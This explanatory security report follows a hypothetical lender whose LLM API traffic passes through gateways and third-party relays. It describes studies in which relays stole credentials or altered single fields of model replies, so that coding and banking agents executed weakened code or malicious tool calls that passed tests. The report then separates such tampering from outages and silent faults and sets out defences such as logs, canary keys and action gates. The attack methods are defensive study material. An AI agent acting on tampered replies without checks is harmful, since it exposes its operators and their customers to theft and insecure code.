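Within the sample, however, the count of nine may be too low, because the researchers could not test every condition that might trigger an attack. A relay that waits for 500 requests before attacking, for example, could have gone undetected.

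*The Cost of Proxies* notes that later use of a planted credential doesn't prove that the owner of the tested relay stole it. Relays often forward traffic to other relays, so the credential may have leaked further along the route.

These chains can also expose customers of honest relays. Liu and colleagues set up 20 poorly protected decoy relays and let strangers find them. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic, including 440 Codex sessions, in which the researchers found 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was acting without asking for approval. A malicious relay owner could have sent commands to those agents, and nobody would have had the chance to refuse them.

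Liu and colleagues also tested three defences that customers can install, but none can prove that a relay passed on the provider's reply unchanged. The lender's safest course is to avoid resellers it can't identify and to ask any relay it uses where the traffic goes next. A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), examines relays' answers, tool permissions and billed usage.

### Traces of an altered reply

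When an attacker edits a genuine reply, the application acts on a different version from the one the provider generated. A difference between the provider's record and the application's is the clearest evidence of alteration. To check for a difference, the lender has to save each reply as the application received it and compare it with the provider's copy, if the provider keeps one. The gateway's log is a weak substitute because anyone who controls the gateway may be able to edit the log.

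| Where the reply changed | What the provider's records may show | What the operator can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's gateway | The original reply, in the operator's own account | New callbacks or other code on the gateway, unfamiliar administrator logins |
| A relay using its own provider account | The original reply, in an account the operator can't open | Only the reply as the application received it |
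| A false address that forwards calls | The operator's key in use from an unfamiliar network address | A changed setting, connections to an unknown server |
| A false address that invents answers | No request at all, and a fall in the operator's usage | A changed setting, connections to an unknown server |
| A library that edits replies inside the application | A normal request and the original reply | An unexpected package or version, changed files |

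The relay is the hardest of these to investigate. A customer with a suspicious reply may have no way to obtain the original, because the contract with the provider belongs to the relay's operator. If an infected library alters a reply before the application logs it, the log will contain only the altered version and will look normal on its own. Comparing it with the provider's copy will still show the change.

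The lender should therefore keep copies of its settings and package versions where the application can't change them. An investigator who finds a false address on day 21 needs to know whether it appeared that morning or three weeks earlier to work out how many of the 42,000 loan files are in doubt.

### Why passed tests miss a changed field

Many operators rely on tests to catch bad output, whatever its cause. Luo and colleagues examined whether tests catch a relay's change to a single field. They ran their own relay on new-api, a popular open-source relay program, and connected it to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

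The relay received a normal reply from the model, then changed one field in the part that the agent executes. It could also use the customer's own key to send the altered reply back to the model, which would reword the surrounding text to match.

The researchers used programming tasks because each could be checked in two ways. Public tests, whose results a developer would normally see, showed whether the code worked, and a hidden check showed whether it was secure.

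Some of the tasks were real bug reports for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Twelve of the 18 reports allowed a suitable change, which gave 60 instances across the five models. The other tasks came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with 100 problems for each model. Honest runs provided the baseline.

| Result | Honest runs | One field changed |
|---|---|---|
| Django: public tests passed | about 60% | 51.7% |
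| Django: hidden security check failed | 10.5% | 69.0% |
| APPS: public tests passed | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| APPS: weakened code among solutions that passed | 0% | 99.7% |

The 69.0% for Django includes fixes that failed their public tests, which a developer would probably have rejected. Based on the two rates, between about 21% and 51.7% of the altered fixes both passed the tests and failed the security check. The APPS figures are clearer, with about 62% of all the altered tasks ending in weakened code that passed its tests.

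The 99.7% is less surprising given that the public tests didn't check for the weakness the relay inserted. Code would pass as long as the change didn't affect the program's normal function. The tests were still useful for checking whether the code worked, but they gave no evidence about whether it was secure or whether the model had written it.

In one Django case, the model wrote a line that made untrusted text safe before a website displayed it. The relay replaced that line with one that skipped the protection, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Claude Code applied the change, all the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models. A careful reviewer could have spotted the line in the code changes, but it looked like part of the agent's own work.

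The lender's format checks have the same weakness, since they accept a rate that is 0.25 points too high. A test that recalculates the rate would catch the error because it checks the value the attacker changed. The lender should first identify the fields that could cause a loss, then check the value of each with at least one test.

The attack also works outside programming. Luo and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. With Claude Opus 4.6 and no defence in place, the relay achieved the attacker's goal in 81.2% of the banking cases. The accounts were simulated, but an agent that moves money has the same weakness as one that edits code.

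### How subtle the change has to be

A July 2026 study, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether cruder changes would work as well. The researchers prepared 400 malicious samples and tried four levels of disguise on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode:

1. The relay discards the model's reply and sends only a malicious tool call, with no explanation.
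2. It keeps the original reply and adds a malicious tool call at the end.
3. It inserts the malicious call and rewrites the explanation to match.
4. It generates the whole reply again, piece by piece, blending the malicious call into the model's usual way of writing.

Without extra protection, none of the agents stopped any version of the attack. The crudest version worked as well as the most refined, so an attacker needs little skill to make an agent act on an altered reply. Disguising the alteration matters only if a person or another program reviews the reply. Lists of permitted commands and reviews by a second model helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack.

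### What the experiments leave open

Luo and colleagues ran all their experiments on an isolated relay they controlled, with no outside users, and chose Django reports that allowed a suitable change. A real attacker would have to find suitable replies in a customer's ordinary traffic without knowing which tests the customer runs. The success rate could be much lower in that setting, though an attacker might need only one success.

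The numbers are also uncertain. The main results come from single runs, and the researchers give a 95% interval of 57.6% to 77.4% for the Django security failures. Those instances come from only 12 bug reports, so another project could give a quite different result. The hidden checks are also an imperfect measure of security.

No developers took part, so the experiments don't show how often an experienced reviewer would notice a changed line. Statistical tests detect only some of the edits. The rewording step leaves a useful clue because it needs an extra call to the model, which roughly doubles the tokens used for that turn. An attacker who skips it avoids the extra usage but may leave an explanation that doesn't match the action.

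It is also unclear whether anyone is making such quiet changes in real attacks. The relays that Liu and colleagues caught inserted malicious commands and software packages, a cruder attack than weakening one line of a correct fix. But quiet changes are the kind their test was least likely to find. Luo and colleagues propose that providers sign the part of each reply that the application executes, so that customers would not have to judge from its content whether someone had altered it.

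## Telling a compromise from an outage or an ordinary fault

Suppose a clerk at the lender finds a loan file with a benchmark rate of 4.25% on a day when the correct rate is 4.00%. An attacker may have changed the number, but a software error is more likely. The lender has to consider both because the two causes require different fixes.

Outside services fail in three broad ways. In an outage, the service stops answering, answers very slowly or returns errors. In a silent fault, some replies are wrong by accident but arrive in the usual form, without an error message. A silent alteration looks the same, but someone caused it on purpose.

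Engineers usually fix a fault by undoing the change that caused it or replacing the broken part. *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) uses floodgates to explain why this isn't enough after an attack. Replacing a water-level sensor that sends wrong readings solves the problem if the sensor is broken, but if an attacker is falsifying the readings, the attacker's way in stays open. Similarly, the lender could correct the rate in every file while a thief still holds a working key.

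### Components that stop and components that give wrong answers

In the simplest model of failure, a component either works correctly or stops. Engineers call stopping a crash or "fail-stop" fault. It is fairly easy to handle, because the rest of the system can detect that the component has stopped responding and switch to a spare.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) examines a harder case, in which a component keeps running but sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. It describes the components as generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. A traitor may send anything, so the model covers both broken and malicious components. Engineers now call such faults arbitrary or Byzantine.

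Suppose the financial provider sends the benchmark rate to two of the lender's servers. Server A receives 4.25%, but server B reports receiving 4.00%. Server A can't tell whether the provider sent two different rates or server B is misreporting. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, whose contents the sender fully controls, the Byzantine generals problem can be solved only if more than two-thirds of the participants are honest, so coping with one traitor takes four participants. With signatures that nobody can forge, it can be solved for any number of traitors. Comparing two unsigned sources can therefore show the lender that they disagree, but not which one is wrong.

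Many real faults fall between a crash and a completely arbitrary answer. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and concluded that subtle faults of this kind caused most of them. They define a gray failure as a case where at least one application detects that a system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy.

In one of their examples, some virtual machines (computers simulated in software) had severe network problems, but the health checks still passed. The monitor relied on "heartbeats", regular signals that a machine is running, which reached it through the host computer rather than the faulty network connection. Recovery did not begin until a user reported the problem.

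A wrong interest rate can be even harder to notice. Huang and colleagues sort cases by whether the monitor and the application each detect a problem, and if neither does, they count no failure. The lender's application detects no problem because it accepts 4.25% as a valid rate, and the provider's monitor detects none either. The lender has to add a check that can detect a wrong value, such as a control question (a test request with a known answer).

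### What uptime measures miss

Providers tend to notice outages quickly. On June 16, 2026, Anthropic's models began returning errors at 17:23 UTC, and the company posted a notice six minutes later. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models failed until 18:00, and requests to Opus 4.8 kept failing at about that rate until 19:20.

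Retries work well against intermittent failures. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of failing, only one request in 1,000 will fail three times in a row. But the application retries only after an error or a timeout, and a reply containing the wrong rate causes neither.

Retries can also prolong an outage. In one incident, OpenAI found that client software kept retrying failed logins, which added load to its systems and slowed recovery in one region.

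Uptime targets, like retries, don't detect wrong answers. A 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the financial API answers every request but returns a wrong rate for 40 of the lender's 2,000 files, its uptime for the day is still 100%.

Status pages give averages and depend on what the provider has already discovered. OpenAI notes on its page that its availability figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. Providers sometimes post notices about more than plain errors. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of the API on October 27, but its first update mentioned only a potential issue under investigation, so an operator could not have told from it whether the replies were slow or wrong.

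Error codes can mislead too. A 429 code normally means that a customer has sent too many requests, which could happen if a thief were using up the lender's quota. But in another outage, OpenAI found that its own systems had wrongly rejected Codex requests with that code. The lender can check its usage record, where a thief's calls would normally appear.

Automation can make a problem return after a repair, so a recurrence alone does not show that an intruder is at work. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on July 25 to a configuration update that prevented an internal service from retrieving user data. Engineers undid the update by about 2:50 a.m. Pacific time. A bug in the deployment system then let an automated process apply it again, causing a second outage from about 4:24 to 4:58.

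### When fallback sends traffic to a compromised route

A gateway that automatically switches to a second provider or route protects the lender against an outage, but it can turn an outage into a security problem if an attacker controls the second route.

Suppose the lender's gateway normally calls the model provider directly and has a cheap relay as a backup. The relay handles no loan files for months, so the lender's daily checks never test it. When the provider goes down, the gateway sends every file through the relay, whose owner can read and change the replies. The error rate falls back to zero, and the monitoring screen shows a successful recovery.

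An attacker with a copied model key may be able to cause the switch without an outage, by exhausting the lender's quota. An intruder with access to the gateway's settings could also add a new address to the list of backups.

Backups may not protect against an outage. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), a blog post, describes overlapping outages on September 3, for which none of the companies gave a clear cause. The author suspects shared cloud services, though users switching between services may also have overloaded them. When the usual backups all fail, staff may be tempted to add any route that still works.

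The lender should allow only backups it would trust with ordinary traffic, and record which route handled each file. It may also be able to wait and process files after the outage ends. A two-hour outage would delay about 170 of its 2,000 files if the work were spread evenly over the day.

### Anthropic's silent faults of August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) is the most detailed public account of a silent fault in a model service. It describes three separate bugs that made some of Claude's replies worse for several weeks, while the service mostly continued to answer normally.

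| Bug | Models and share of requests | Start | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | August 5 | September 4 |
| Servers inserted out-of-place characters | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4: no share given | August 25 | September 2 |
| Software dropped the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3: no share given | August 26 | September 4 |

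The routing bug sent some short requests to servers set up for a longer context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The bug affected few requests until August 29, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. The share of misrouted requests peaked two days later.

About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can reach many users because each user sends many requests. Huang and colleagues make the same point about data centres with a formula. If a request involves *m* randomly chosen paths through *n* switches, the chance that it meets one particular faulty switch is

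1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*

The chance approaches 100% as *m* grows. Similarly, if each message had an independent 0.8% chance of getting a bad reply, a user would have a 30% chance of at least one after about 45 messages.

The real pattern was less even because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once a user's request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too, so some customers had repeated trouble while others had none. An operator might easily have mistaken this for an attack on particular users.

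The second bug came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone writing in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or a programmer might get code with an obvious error. Such mistakes suggest a fault, because an attacker who wanted the lender to accept false loan terms would have little reason to add Thai text.

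The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software chooses among the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find those tokens faster. For certain combinations of model and workload, the method returned completely wrong results and could discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

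The compiler bug was particularly hard to reproduce. Its behavior changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so an operator who repeats a suspicious request and gets a good answer has not ruled out a fault.

### Why it took so long to find

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual feedback. It began investigating in late August and released a fix for the routing bug on September 4, 30 days after the bug began. Willison (2025) quotes a status notice, published about five weeks after the problems began, in which the company said "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company identified Opus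 3 as affected on September 12 and closed the incident on September 17.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releasing changes to small groups first, but it says these measures missed the problem for several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad step did not always spoil the final answer. The evaluations were also noisy, which made a small decline hard to see. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed trouble. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

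The company responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also asked users for more reports.

At the time, an operator could have sent the same test questions to Anthropic's own API and to its models on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and might have seen a difference. The routing bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two bugs didn't affect either platform. But a compromised gateway on one of the routes could produce the same difference, so the comparison would have helped locate the problem without showing whether anyone had caused it deliberately.

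### Later faults and deliberate downgrades

Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces a month of complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make replies faster. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10.
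- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

These changes exposed applications built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, but not those that called the models directly, because the API was unaffected. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

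Of these faults, the 25-word instruction is the most similar to an attack on stored objects. One line added to the standing instructions made a product worse, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. A thief who could edit the lender's prompt might cause a change just as hard to detect from overall quality.

Some complaints have no single explanation. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated user reports of worse results. The team found slightly poorer performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. It found no large fault that would explain a steady decline. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced fixes for two other Codex problems in May 2026 but published no postmortem.

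A provider may also weaken replies on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety document disclosed that the model would give worse answers to some requests about developing advanced AI. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* quotes the document as saying that this "will not be visible to the user". The company dropped the secrecy within days. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that it promised to switch flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8 and to give API customers a reason for any refusal. The policy was unlikely to affect work on a loan file, but an AI developer who noticed weaker answers that week could have wrongly suspected a relay or gateway.

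### Comparing the signs

None of the following signs is conclusive, but together they can help the lender decide where to look.

| Sign | Outage | Silent fault | Silent alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error codes | Many, though the code may mislead | Few or none | Few or none |
| Timing | Starts suddenly and usually lasts minutes or hours | Often starts after a software release and may last weeks | May follow a key leak, strange login or new package |
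| Whom it affects | Usually many customers | A share of requests, often across many customers | Often one operator, route or type of file, but many customers after a provider breach |
| Direction of errors | Usually none, because answers are missing | Often mixed, but an outdated value can push them all one way | Often favours one party |
| Repetition | A retry may succeed | The error may come and go | A changed stored object may give the same error each time, while a relay may act only under certain conditions |
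| Changed settings | Often on the provider's side | Often on the provider's side, sometimes in the operator's own release | Perhaps an unexplained change on the operator's side, but none if a relay is dishonest |

The direction of the errors can help distinguish a compromise from a fault, because an attacker usually wants to gain something. A random fault in the lender's system might make some rates too high and others too low, but if every wrong rate is too high, somebody may be profiting from it.

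However, an outdated rate can also push every error in the same direction. If the benchmark rate fell from 4.25% to 4.00% last week, a server that still holds the old rate would make every wrong value 0.25 points too high. The lender should compare the wrong values with earlier correct ones before treating their direction as a sign of theft.

### Working out the odds

An example with invented numbers shows how a sign of compromise should change the lender's opinion. Suppose silent faults are 50 times as common as compromises, and the errors all favour one party in 60% of compromises and 1% of faults.

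Out of 5,100 incidents, 100 would be compromises and 5,000 would be faults. The one-sided pattern would appear in 60 of the compromises and 50 of the faults, so a lender that sees it would be facing a compromise in 60 of 110 cases, or about 55%. Before the lender checked for the pattern, the chance was about 2%.

The general rule is

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign in a compromise ÷ chance of the sign in a fault)

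Here that gives (1/50) × (0.60/0.01) = 60/50. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Odds of compromise to fault | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 to 50 | 55% |
| The pattern appears in 5% of faults | 60 to 250 | 19% |
| Faults are 500 times as common | 60 to 500 | 11% |
| The pattern appears in only 10% of compromises | 10 to 50 | 17% |
| Faults are only 5 times as common | 60 to 5 | 92% |

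The last row might describe a lender that has just discovered a malicious package on its gateway. Chockalingam and colleagues' floodgate model similarly combines conditions that make an attack or a failure more likely with the results of tests run after the problem appears. They initially expect a technical failure because it is more common than an attack.

They also had to rely on experts' estimates, because data on attacks were scarce and the organisations involved would not share them. The lender has even less evidence, given the lack of known cases, so the true ratio could be far from 50 to 1. The calculation still shows which assumption matters most and what the lender should check next.

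A single outdated value could put the same wrong rate in forty files, so those files count as one piece of evidence, not forty. An unfamiliar administrator login would be additional evidence of an attack, unless it came from an engineer who was already working on the fault.

### Signs an attacker can remove

A careful attacker can make an alteration look more like a fault by changing only some replies, including a few errors that benefit nobody, or starting during a known provider incident. Two of the relays that Liu and colleagues caught acted only under certain conditions. An intruder on the gateway may also be able to restore its settings and delete log entries.

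The absence of these signs is therefore weak evidence against a compromise. In the invented example, finding errors in both directions would lower the chance of a compromise from about 2% to 0.8%. If careful attackers left the one-sided pattern in only 10% of cases, the same finding would lower it only to about 1.8%.

An attacker has more trouble tampering with records kept elsewhere, such as the provider's copy of a reply or a separate backup of the settings. An attacker who wants money has to receive it somehow, so the lender can look for people or companies that gained from the incorrect files. That search won't help if the attacker only wanted to cause damage.

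### Questions for the person on call

The person on call can work through these questions in order:

1. **Could more wrong replies cause harm now?** If so, hold loan approvals, payments and other actions that depend on them. Save copies of the replies, logs and settings before anyone restarts or reinstalls the software.
2. **Are there errors or timeouts?** If so, check for an outage, but also look for unfamiliar usage and find out whether the gateway has switched to a backup.
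3. **What do the wrong files have in common?** Compare their times, routes, models, stored documents and package versions with those of correct files.
4. **Is there a simple explanation for the wrong value?** It may be yesterday's rate, a rate for another currency or a number in the wrong units.
5. **Has anything changed on the lender's side?** Compare current settings and stored objects with saved copies, and ask the named member of staff about each change.
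6. **Does the provider's copy match the reply the application received?** A match points to the provider, its data or a stored object. A mismatch points to the route or the application's own software, although a bug there could also have changed the reply.
7. **Who gained from the errors?** Check this even if a recent software release seems to explain them.

The lender should first hold the affected files, whether a thief or a programmer caused the error, because a borrower whose rate is 0.25 points too high overpays in both cases.

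Replacing a key can also make sense before the lender knows whether it was stolen. If a replacement costs $1,000 in staff time and leaving a stolen key in use would cost $100,000, replacement is worthwhile when the chance of theft is above 1%. In the invented example, the chance was already about 2% before anyone examined the direction of the errors.

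## Watching logs and blocking unsafe actions

The person on call can answer most of those questions only if the lender was already keeping the right records. The lender also needs checks that run before the application acts, because records don't stop a false loan from reaching the loan system.

### Signs of a stolen key or a changed path

| Record | Possible sign of a compromise | Common innocent explanation |
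|---|---|---|
| Provider's usage figures for each key | Calls at odd hours, or to a model the application never uses | A developer is testing with the live key |
| Network addresses | Calls from an unfamiliar address | The application has moved to new servers |
| Lists of keys and users | A key or administrator that nobody recognises | A colleague created a service account |
| Prompts, files and webhooks | An edit that no member of staff reported | Staff updated the lending policy without recording it |
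| Gateway routes | A new backup or a different provider address | An engineer added it during an outage |
| Gateway callbacks | New code that runs on every request | A software upgrade |

The signs are easier to spot if each application has its own key. The lender's live application calls one model about 2,000 times a day, so a single call to a different model stands out. If developers use the same key as the application, nobody will notice that call.

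By default, only the owners of an OpenAI organisation can see its usage figures, but owners can create a custom role with permission to view them. Someone in finance could then check the figures every day without being able to change keys or files.

The lender should also record its gateway's outgoing connections. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a LiteLLM flaw, published in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the gateway send its provider keys to a server they chose. The gateway checked each request against an incomplete list of forbidden settings. A firewall that allows connections only to named providers should block this kind of transfer and record the attempt, even before anyone knows about the flaw.

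### What OpenAI and Anthropic record

OpenAI's *Audit Logs* describes each entry as a record of a user action or a configuration change. It lists 59 types of event, including creating, updating or deleting an API key and activating or deactivating a certificate. Ordinary model calls do not count as user actions or configuration changes here, so the lender has to look for them in its usage figures.

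An organisation owner has to switch the log on. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, an owner can then switch it off only by contacting OpenAI support. A thief with an owner's password therefore can't quietly switch it off in the settings.

Anthropic calls its equivalent the Activity Feed. The feed includes changes to API keys, roles and permissions, according to Elastic's *Anthropic*, a guide to importing it into monitoring software. Entries can include the user's email address and network address. Reading the feed also creates an entry, so the lender can see whether an intruder has read it. Anthropic keeps entries for six years, according to its *Design your compliance integration*.

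The feed leaves out the text of prompts and replies. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says the company's compliance service exposes no message content for API traffic. An investigator could learn from the feed who created a key, but not whether a reply changed on its way to the lender. To check that, the lender has to save its own copies of replies.

The six-year period applies only to Anthropic's feed. OpenAI's Compliance Logs Platform, a separate service for ChatGPT workspaces, keeps data for 30 days. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* advises customers who need a longer record to download the logs continuously. The lender should do the same with its API audit log, because a wrong rate can go unnoticed for 21 days and a 30-day record would leave little time to investigate.

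A log can also stop working without anyone noticing. In February 2026, a missing setting prevented OpenAI's systems from writing API audit log entries. OpenAI had no alert for a drop in entries and learned of the problem from a customer. Engineers deployed a fix a little over two hours after opening the incident, but it worked only for new entries, so they had to look for ways to recover the missing ones.

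The lender can test for this by once a day creating and deleting a key with no permissions and checking that both events appear. It can also find out what the log covers by making a harmless change, such as adding an empty document to a test vector store, and looking for the entry.

### Comparing live settings with approved copies

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash, and changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. When staff approve a new lending policy, the lender can save its hash. A scheduled program then reads the live policy, calculates its hash and raises an alarm if the two hashes differ.

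The same method works for prompts and for the gateway's settings file. Obsidian Security recommends checking the gateway's code as well, because an intruder who can run commands there could change the code without changing the settings. For a vector store, the lender has to compare the whole list of documents, because a thief could add a false policy without changing the real one.

The checking program needs its own read-only key and should run on a machine that the gateway can't control. The approved hashes should be stored on that machine too, because a thief who can edit both the policy and its saved hash won't set off the alarm.

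If the program runs once an hour, up to about 83 loan files could go through between a change and the alarm. A thief could also restore the original policy before the next check. Checking before every file would leave much less time for this, but it would delay each loan and add another service that can fail.

### Planted credentials

A canary credential is a key that exists only to reveal unauthorised use. The lender could create a cloud key with no permissions and leave it among the gateway's environment variables, where malicious packages look for secrets. No program uses the key. If someone tries it, they gain no access, but the cloud company records the attempt and the lender receives an alert.

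False alarms should be rare, though a security scanner or a curious employee might cause one. The lender should use different canaries for the gateway, the build server and the code repository, so that an alert also shows where the leak happened.

A canary key raises an alert only if the thief tries it. A thief who tests every stolen key will trigger the alert, but one who picks a single key at random from five, one of which is the canary, has a one in five chance of triggering it. Canaries are therefore useful against the common trade in stolen access, where thieves test keys in bulk.

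They are less useful against an intruder who ignores the credentials and edits replies. A relay may also be unsafe even if no one has used the credentials, because its owner can keep a copy of every secret without using any of them.

### Matching replies with the provider's bill

The lender makes one model call for each loan file, so 2,000 replies in a day should match 2,000 calls on the provider's bill.

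If the application logged 2,000 replies but the provider billed only 1,960, the other 40 may have come from somewhere else, such as a fake server that invents answers or a gateway that sends some requests to a cheaper model. If the provider billed 2,040, someone may be using a copy of the key, or software between the application and the provider could be sending edited drafts back to the model for rewording, as the experimental relay built by Luo and colleagues did.

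Ordinary causes can produce the same gaps. A gateway may cache answers and reuse one when the same request arrives again, which lowers the bill. This should almost never happen with loan files because each one is different, so the lender can switch the cache off to rule out this cause. Retries can raise the bill, because if the connection drops after the model has finished, the provider may charge for both the lost reply and the second attempt.

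Time zones can also explain the whole difference. A lender in New York might count replies from midnight to midnight local time, while the provider uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is five hours ahead in winter. The provider's Monday then runs from 7 p.m. on Sunday to 7 p.m. on Monday in New York. If the lender counts 2,000 replies on Monday, including 400 after 7 p.m., and received 360 after 7 p.m. on Sunday, the provider's Monday total is 2,000 − 400 + 360 = 1,960. This gap is harmless and disappears when both sides count over the same hours.

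Suppose the lender has matched the hours and the main provider's bill still shows 1,960 calls. A backup provider's bill shows it answered 22 requests. The application's log shows six timeouts, each followed by a successful retry, but the lender can't tell how many of those timeouts the main provider charged for. The main provider's bill should therefore show between 1,978 and 1,984 calls, which leaves 18 to 24 replies unexplained. If the main provider breaks its figures down by hour, the lender may be able to narrow the search to about 83 files for each hour with a gap.

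The figures must come directly from the provider, over a connection that doesn't pass through the gateway and with a key that the gateway doesn't hold. Otherwise, an intruder on the gateway could change the count to 2,000 or label the false replies as cached answers. Customers of a relay usually can't do this check because the provider bills the relay, and the relay's own figures may be false.

Small gaps are easier to see in a running total. Suppose the unexplained difference normally varies by about 15 calls a day in either direction. An attacker who replaces ten replies a day is hard to notice on any one day, but after 21 days the total is 210 calls short. If the normal differences are independent and average zero, they would typically add up to about 69 calls (15 × √21) over the same period.

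A serious weakness of comparing totals is that it misses an intruder who changes 4.00% to 4.25% in a genuine reply, because the number of calls stays the same. Two discrepancies can also cancel out, for example if a thief makes 40 calls with the lender's key on a day when a false server sends 40 replies. The lender has to check the loan itself to catch these cases.

### Checks before an action

A gate is a piece of ordinary code that decides whether the application may carry out a tool call. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, defines one as a fixed rule:

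*g*(tool name, inputs, current records) → allow or reject

The rule doesn't call a model or change any records. It gives the same answer every time for the same inputs and records, so the lender can test it. A persuasive explanation in the model's reply doesn't affect the rule's answer.

For the lender, the most useful rule adds the 2.00-point margin to the benchmark rate and rejects any loan whose interest rate differs from the result. With the benchmark at 4.00%, the gate rejects a tool call for 6.25%. The gate should fetch the benchmark over its own connection, because a gateway that altered the model's reply might have altered the benchmark too. The rule won't help if the financial provider supplies the wrong benchmark.

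If the application also pays out loans, the gate can check the payee and the amount. A fixed list of permitted payees would block payments to most borrowers, because most are new. *NetInjectBench* (2026) found the same problem with agents that manage computer networks, where a fixed list of permitted actions blocked every legitimate high-impact change. In one test, a gate that also checked approval records let through all 30 approved changes. The lender's gate could check whether staff had verified the borrower's bank account. The application must not be able to edit that record, or an attacker could mark a false account as verified before requesting payment.

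Payment limits reduce the loss when another check fails. The lender needs both a limit on each payment and a daily limit for each payee, because an attacker could split a large payment into smaller ones.

If a clerk spends two minutes approving each file, 2,000 files a day take about 67 hours, which is a full day's work for more than eight people. Reviewing only 40 unusual files takes 80 minutes. The clerk should see the amount, rate and payee exactly as the application will enter them, next to figures from the lender's own records. The model's explanation is a poor basis for approval because an attacker who changes the action can change the explanation too.

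### When the check itself fails

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open, meaning that if a gate crashes, the software records the error and carries out the action anyway. This is meant to avoid blocking legitimate actions because of a programming mistake. *Route Before Response* (2026), a design for customer-service software, instead stops the action when it repeatedly fails to match a customer's request to an item on an approved list, and the model cannot override that decision.

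The lender's gate should fail closed for loan terms and payments. If the gate can't fetch the benchmark rate, it should hold the file until it can. A fault in the gate may then delay hundreds of files, but staff will notice the queue and can process the files later.

Some tools fail open, meaning they let an action through when the check on it fails, unless the developer takes care. In Claude Code, a developer can add a hook, a small program that inspects each tool call before it runs, but the hook blocks a call only by explicitly refusing it. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that if the hook crashes or takes too long, the call continues through the usual permission process, and in a session with automatic approval it runs. A mistyped file path can also disable the hook without warning. The lender should therefore test its own gate every day with a harmless forbidden action,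 such as a test loan with the wrong rate, and confirm that the gate rejects it.

### How well the defences work in tests

Liu and colleagues built their own relay to test three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help. The first was a fail-closed gate, which blocked commands that downloaded from unapproved internet domains or installed unapproved packages. The second was anomaly screening, which gave each tool call a score based on suspicious features. The third was an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results:

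| Test | Gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Commands replaced by the attacker's | 100% blocked | 89.0% flagged |
| Package names replaced by similar ones | 100% blocked | 50.0% flagged |
| Attacks that wait for a trigger | Not measured | 50.9% flagged |
| False alarms on harmless commands | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The log doesn't appear in the table because it blocks nothing.

The researchers generated all the commands with their own programs. They tested the gate on 1,000 harmless commands and 1,000 malicious ones, with the malicious commands split equally between the first two kinds of attack. Downloads from legitimate mirror sites missing from the list of approved domains caused all ten false alarms.

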